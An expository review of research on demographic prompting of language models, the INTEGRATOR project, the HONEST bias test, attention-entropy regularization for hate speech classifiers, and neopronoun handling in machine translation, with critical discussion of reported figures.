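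When the test included new texts but annotators the model had already seen, profiles improved the predictions. Identification numbers improved them much more, and adding the profile to the number brought no substantial further gain. When the annotators were new, profiles barely helped. If the model had learned how, for example, Black women with degrees tend to rate emails, it should have been able to apply this to Black women with degrees who were not in its training data.

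To find out what the model had learned, the team separated annotators with a unique profile from those who shared a profile with many others. The gains were largest for unique profiles, while common profiles brought no consistent benefit. The model was using rare combinations of attributes to identify individual annotators, whose rating patterns it had learned. Fleisig and colleagues had found in 2023 that demographics worked better than identification numbers, so the result may depend on the data and the type of model. But the test on new annotators is the relevant one for simulating people who have not been asked for their ratings.

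### When profiles help, and whom

Sociodemographic prompting needs no such training, which explains much of its appeal. Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, found that including gender, race and age in a prompt influences the labels, contrary to earlier studies. Several papers from 2026 examine when this influence improves the answers.

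Giving models more demographic detail does not seem to help. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tried every combination of the available attributes with five open models on five tasks. They measured agreement with human ratings on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement usually peaked with one to three attributes and fell with the full profile. On toxicity, naming an annotator's sexual orientation and politics raised Mistral's agreement from 0.276 to 0.323. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no profile, and adding race lowered Llama's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252.

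The peak scores are probably somewhat too high. Kamruzzaman and colleagues report the best combination of each size. Eight attributes make 28 possible pairs but only one full profile, so there were many more chances for a pair to score well by luck. This does not explain the losses on politeness.

Averages can also hide which models benefit from a demographic profile. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) compared the distribution of ratings from 23 open models with those from real groups of annotators. Without a profile, the models most closely matched white and college-educated annotators. Adding profiles improved the match for 10 of the 11 base models, which have only learned to continue text. Among the 12 models further trained to follow instructions, profiles improved the match for five, worsened it for five and made no difference for two.

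For these instruction-trained models, profiles improved the match with white annotators and with men, but worsened it with Black and Asian annotators and with women. The match worsened mostly on offensiveness. Asking a model to answer as a Black annotator lowered its match with real Black annotators by 0.074, and asking it to answer as a Black woman lowered the match by 0.087. No minority profile worsened the match on politeness. Larger models matched people better overall, but profiles helped them no more than they helped small models.

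Occhipinti and colleagues traced the harm to models exaggerating differences between groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than average, but the profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women rated comments only 0.003 above average, but the word "woman" raised the models' ratings by 0.039. The models were reproducing an expectation that women take offence more easily, which the women's ratings did not support. In Hovy's terms, this outcome should cause the most concern, because giving models demographic information works best for people they already served well.

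The choice between predicting individuals and predicting groups explains some of the conflicting results. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, treat a judgement as the sum of three parts:

y = c + δ + ε

Here c is how people in general see the text, δ is a shift associated with the person's demographic profile, and ε is personal variation that the profile doesn't explain. For one person, ε is much larger than δ. Averaging over n people reduces the variance of ε from σ² to σ²/n, so with 25 people it is one twenty-fifth as large, while shifts that the group shares remain. In the three data sets examined, no single attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people rated the same text.

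Their results follow this pattern. Adding profiles to the prompt raised the models' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on offensive and inoffensive texts) from 58.7% to 58.9% for individual judgements, and from 67.3% to 68.0% for the verdict of all annotators together. Accuracy on the collective verdict reached 69.0% when the model first reasoned about how the text might strike someone with the given profile. Profiles alone improved estimates of the share of people offended more sharply, reducing the mean squared error from 0.191 to 0.132.

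Some of that fall may have little to do with demographics. Without profiles, the model gets the same input for every annotator and answers yes or no, so its average answer will tend towards unanimity. Different profiles lead to different answers, and when the public is divided, a more divided prediction will usually be closer to the public's actual split. Wang and colleagues found that profiles made models less likely to predict that everyone agrees. Shuffling the profiles, as Orlikowski and colleagues did in 2023, would show how much of the gain depends on matching each annotator to the correct profile.

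*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which Hovy co-wrote, reports that simple step-by-step reasoning helped some models predict disagreement among annotators, but that the kind of reasoning models learn from tasks with checkable answers made them worse at it.

In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) split a hate speech collection into training and test sets in 1,400 ways. Demographic profiles helped most when annotators largely agreed on the training texts but disagreed on the test texts, when training data was plentiful, and when the same kinds of people appeared in both sets. They then built a model that uses the profile mainly when its prediction from the text alone is uncertain.

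They measured the result by AUC, the chance (here as a percentage) that a model ranks a random hateful text above a random harmless one. Their model gained only 0.16 or 0.32 points on the large hate speech collection, depending on the underlying pretrained model, and 2.27 or 4.16 points on a smaller collection of offensive comments. But the smaller collection had the same annotators in training and testing, so the model could have used their profiles to identify them individually. The larger collection had different annotators in testing, so its results are a better guide to how the method would work for people the model hasn't seen.

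More elaborate designs may do better. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2026) send texts to different parts of a model according to the annotator's demographics, and report that this represents variation between groups better than earlier models. In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Coltekin (2026) report better results from learned representations of people's backgrounds than from attaching demographic attributes to the text.

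How much demographic information helps also depends on the topic. In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) had nine models predict the opinions of 5,775 users of a debating website. Average F1 was 50.5 with no information about the user, 56.0 with demographics, 56.5 with the user's earlier opinions and 57.8 with both. Demographics helped most on politics and religion, and little on sport or entertainment. However, the demographics included users' political and religious ideology, which can be nearly the same as the opinion being predicted, as with an agnostic's opinion about God.

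### Stereotyping and privacy

To use profiles on individual texts, a company would have to collect or guess its users' age, gender or race. The gains seem too small to justify this, particularly since most Trustpilot users chose not to give such information. They are mostly below one point, and were smallest in the studies with the strictest controls. Removing names would not make the data anonymous, because four coarse attributes could single out some annotators in the 2025 study. Cai and Zafarani say that demographic-aware systems should operate only with informed consent and strong privacy protections.

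Estimating what a whole group thinks is a more promising use of demographic information, and it does not require data on every user. Stereotypes also do the most damage here, because people can mistake the model's exaggeration for the group's opinion. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports that prompting with profiles often fails for the groups it is supposed to represent. It uses labels from real people to correct the model's estimates, which costs more than prompting alone but bases the estimates partly on the group's own answers.

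## The INTEGRATOR project and its tests of what models write

INTEGRATOR was Hovy's project to build demographic factors into NLP models. In September 2020, the European Research Council awarded him a Starting Grant of €1,498,937, which covered the project's whole cost, according to *Incorporating Demographic Factors into Natural Language Processing Models*, its entry in the European Commission's research database, CORDIS. When Bocconi University announced the award, Hovy planned to recruit three postdoctoral researchers over five years. The project's third progress report covers the 18 months from March 2024 to August 2025. If the first two reporting periods were equally long, work began in March 2021 and the five years ended in February 2026.

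### Aims and reported results

INTEGRATOR's official description lists aims in theory, data and algorithms. Hovy's team planned to identify the demographic factors that affect NLP systems, classify and measure the resulting bias, and create new data sets. They would then use the data to build systems that adapt to their users. As an example of a system that doesn't adapt, Hovy described a smart assistant that gives a five-year-old and a scientist the same explanation of why it gets dark in the evening.

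The project's theoretical work went best, producing the conceptual papers of 2021 and several ways of measuring bias. For the work on data, the team's progress report on CORDIS lists Twitter-Demographer, a tool that helps researchers add information to Twitter data. The tool became less useful when the supply of new Twitter data stopped.

The project's work on algorithms fared worst. The team planned to build "demographically aware input representations", numbers that represent a text and also reflect who wrote it, much like Hovy's separate word embeddings for women and men in 2015. The team concedes that large pretrained models have made representation learning "sadly obsolete". It also originally planned to use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, but the report describes no results from it.

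The team is less frank elsewhere. They present the 2022 study by Hung and colleagues as progress towards "unprecedented performance" without mentioning that it found no gain from demographic knowledge. They also write that even simple language technology is "ineffective" for women and young people, a much stronger claim than the measured gaps justify. The claims that the project's papers "revolutionized" or "transformed" the field, and that an unnamed preprint influenced two industrial models, are the team's own assessments.

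The team counts 30 publications. The official list at CORDIS also has 30, all from 2021 to 2023, and Hovy is an author of 25 of those. Many are about how models treat the people mentioned in a text rather than how well models work for the people who write it. The progress report mentions some of these, including work on a test called HONEST, a method for training hate speech classifiers and a study of pronouns in machine translation.

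### HONEST: counting hurtful completions

In *HONEST*, Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy (2021) measured how often language models finish a sentence about a woman or a man with a hurtful word. They wrote 15 templates, such as "X dreams of being a ___", and filled them with 14 female and 14 male terms, such as "woman" and "boys". This gave 420 sentences in each of six languages: English, Italian, French, Portuguese, Romanian and Spanish. Native speakers checked the sentences in the five languages other than English, where articles and adjectives often have to match the gender of the subject.

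The researchers tested two kinds of pretrained model. BERT models fill in a blank, usually with one word, and GPT-2 models continue the sentence, often with several. For each sentence, the researchers took the K most likely completions and looked for words from HurtLex, a multilingual list of hurtful words sorted into categories. The score is the share of completions that contain one:

HONEST = (number of hurtful completions) / (|T| × K)

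where |T| is the number of filled-in templates.

Suppose a model gives five completions (K = 5) for each of two sentences, "The woman dreams of being a ___" and "The man dreams of being a ___". For the woman, it gives "doctor", "mother", "star", "prostitute" and "bitch". For the man, it gives "doctor", "father", "star", "pilot" and "king". If only "prostitute" and "bitch" are on the list, the score is 2 / (2 × 5), or 20%. The score would be the same if each sentence had received one insult. HONEST therefore measures how hurtful a model's completions are overall, and the results must be split by gender to show a difference between women and men.

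Nozza and colleagues found words from the category for prostitution in about 9% of completions for women and 1.4% for men. Words for homosexuality appeared in about 4% of completions for men and 1.2% for women, but this difference comes mostly from Italian and French. In English, both kinds of model produced these words slightly more often for women.

The paper's headline result is that models complete a sentence with a hurtful word 4.3% of the time. This appears to be an average over the categories of hurtful words, because averaging the category percentages gives exactly that number. The overall HONEST scores are higher, averaging about 6.8% across the 23 models when K is 20.

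Comparisons between models are even less reliable. GPT-2 models scored far higher than BERT models, partly because they generate more words and a single match is enough to count. Nozza and colleagues also call CamemBERT, a French model, the most hurtful of the BERT type. One version scored 18.57% on its first completion alone but 7.07% over its first 20, below an Italian model at 9.12%. Another French model, FlauBERT, had the lowest score of all over 20 completions, so the results don't show a problem with French models in general.

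The word list misses some insults to women. The Italian list, for example, includes the masculine *cretino* ("moron") but not the feminine *cretina*. The word list also counts "he is gay" as hurtful, though Nozza and colleagues acknowledge that such a sentence need not be. They argue that a model still shouldn't offer someone's sexual orientation as the first completion of a general sentence.

### Making a classifier read more of the sentence

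Hate speech classifiers often misclassify text containing identity terms, which are words for social groups such as "gay", "Muslim" or "woman". If these words mostly appear in hateful training examples, a classifier may flag "As a Muslim woman, I agree" as hateful. The usual remedies need a list of words to protect, so someone has to think of every group in advance. In *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022), Attanasio, Nozza, Hovy and colleagues looked for a method that needs no list.

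Their method changes how BERT distributes its attention. At each of its twelve layers, BERT rebuilds its representation of every word as a weighted mix of all the words in the sentence. The weights add up to 1. Entropy measures how widely a word spreads them:

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ log aᵢⱼ

where aᵢⱼ is the weight that word i gives to word j. In a sentence of four words, a word that gives 0.97 to itself and 0.01 to each of the others has an entropy of about 0.17. One that gives 0.25 to each has an entropy of 1.39, the maximum for four words. (The actual method averages and smooths the weights first.)

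Training normally minimises only the classification error, L_C. Attanasio and colleagues subtracted the average entropy H^ℓ of each layer ℓ, multiplied by a constant α that sets the strength of the effect:

L = L_C − α Σ_ℓ H^ℓ

This training method penalizes a classifier for building a word's representation from too little context. The penalty is meant to make the classifier interpret "girl" using the words around it. The same measure also identifies the words that an ordinary classifier relies on too heavily, which have the lowest entropy. In the English data on misogyny, these included "girls", "shut" and "trying".

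To test the method, the team used artificial sentences such as "I love all ___" and "I hate all ___", so that each identity term appeared equally often in harmless and hateful sentences. They measured AUC, here how reliably the classifier ranks hateful sentences above harmless ones with the same identity term, where 50% is no better than guessing. They also reported F1 for hateful sentences and an average over both classes, from which one can work out F1 for the harmless sentences:

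| Training data | AUC, ordinary BERT | AUC, new method | Harmless F1, ordinary BERT | Harmless F1, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, misogyny | 70.97 | 80.08 | 51.8 | 54.6 |
| Italian, misogyny | 47.30 | 48.59 | 18.3 | 18.6 |
| English, several targets | 69.38 | 74.31 | 60.8 | 12.7 |

The method clearly succeeded only in the first row, where it improved both measures without making the classifier worse on real tweets. In Italian, both versions did slightly worse than guessing on the artificial sentences. On the third data set, the new classifier ranked sentences better but labelled far more of the harmless ones as hateful, the mistake the method was meant to prevent. This is probably because 88% of the training tweets in that set were hateful. A different threshold for calling a sentence hateful might help, but someone would have to choose it.

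The case against word lists is stronger. A rival method using a list of 24 identity terms reached an AUC of 78.11 on the English misogyny test. When the team removed "woman" and "women" from the list, the score fell to 68.58, below that of ordinary BERT. Leaving a group off the list can therefore produce a worse classifier than using no list.

### Pronouns in machine translation

In *What about em?* (2023), Lauscher, Nozza, Hovy and colleagues tested how Google Translate, Microsoft Bing and DeepL handle English pronouns. They tested "he", "she" and "they", as well as neopronouns, which are newer pronouns that some people choose for themselves. The neopronouns included "xe", "ey", "vam" (from "vampire"), an emoji and the number 0.

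The researchers wrote or adapted 20 sentence templates, four for each grammatical case, and filled them with eight sets of pronouns. Four extra sentences for "themself" brought the total to 164. They translated the sentences into Danish, Farsi, French, German and Italian, though DeepL did not offer Farsi. Native speakers then judged whether each translation was grammatical, whether it kept the meaning, and what had happened to the pronoun.

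The share of grammatical translations was up to 16 percentage points lower than with "he" and "she", depending on the type of pronoun. The share that kept the full meaning, including the pronoun's, was up to 47 points lower. Even with "they", only half of the Italian translations were grammatical. One German translation rendered "Olivia found eir ring" as "Olivia fand einen Eir-Ring", as if "Eir" were a kind of ring.

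The systems copied "xe", "ey" and "vam" unchanged in about 58% of cases. When they translated "xe" or "ey", they chose a gendered pronoun 56% of the time. They copied the emoji unchanged in 68% of translations. When they chose an existing singular pronoun instead, it was gendered 73% of the time. In a smaller Danish-to-English test, the neutral pronoun *hen* became "he" in roughly 72% of cases and never "they".

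Some of these results are hard to count as errors, because German and Italian have no officially recognised neutral pronoun and a translator needs some workaround. In their main survey, Lauscher and colleagues asked 44 people likely to be affected what they would prefer. The most popular choice was a pronoun in the target language that expresses the same identity, but many preferred to avoid pronouns, copy the original or list several. The researchers recommend letting users choose, which is sensible when people translate their own biographies but helps less when a colleague translates an email about them.

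### Template scores and real use

A template has no real author, so these tests can't reveal error disparities between speakers or replace the studies of accent and class.

Still, a model that mishandles words about a group may work worse for that group's members. If Muslim women mention their religion and gender more often than other people do, a classifier that mishandles those words will delete more of their harmless posts. Attanasio and colleagues would have needed posts by known authors to measure this. A bad translation may also harm someone who uses "xe", whether or not they wrote the original.

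Word lists also miss politely worded prejudice. "Women are good at cooking" contains no insult, and Nozza and colleagues left such stereotypes to future work. For this reason, *Measuring Harmful Representations in Scandinavian Language Models* (2022) combines HONEST with Perspective, a tool that scores the toxicity of whole sentences. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) warns that gaps in the word list can leave hurtful expressions undetected.

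A high HONEST score doesn't show that a model will harm its users. Nozza and colleagues ask whether BERT or GPT-2 could cause such harm in commercial products, but they don't test this. To find out, researchers would have to score a range of models and check whether those with the highest scores also write the most hurtful text in real conversations. Few people ask a chatbot to finish "The woman is known as", so a model could do badly on the templates and cause little harm in practice. It could also do well on them and still demean someone in a long conversation about their job.

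Other developers and researchers have nevertheless used the test. *FairBelief* (2024) reports more hurtful completions from Vicuna, BLOOM and GPT-2 than from the other model families it compares, and more for female terms than for male ones. The developers of StarCoder 2, a model for writing computer code, also used HONEST. In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), they found that their models produced roughly as much harmful content as the others they tested. They let each completion run to 50 tokens (words or parts of words) and counted any match with the list. Longer completions have more chances to match, so these scores can't be compared with those for BERT's single words.

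These results are for models from early 2024 or before, and the translation results are for systems from 2023 or earlier. The percentages don't show how the chatbots and translators of 2026 perform, which may do much better or may fail in ways these templates don't detect. *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package for testing fairness, includes HONEST, but the example in its instructions still uses GPT-2, a model from 2019.
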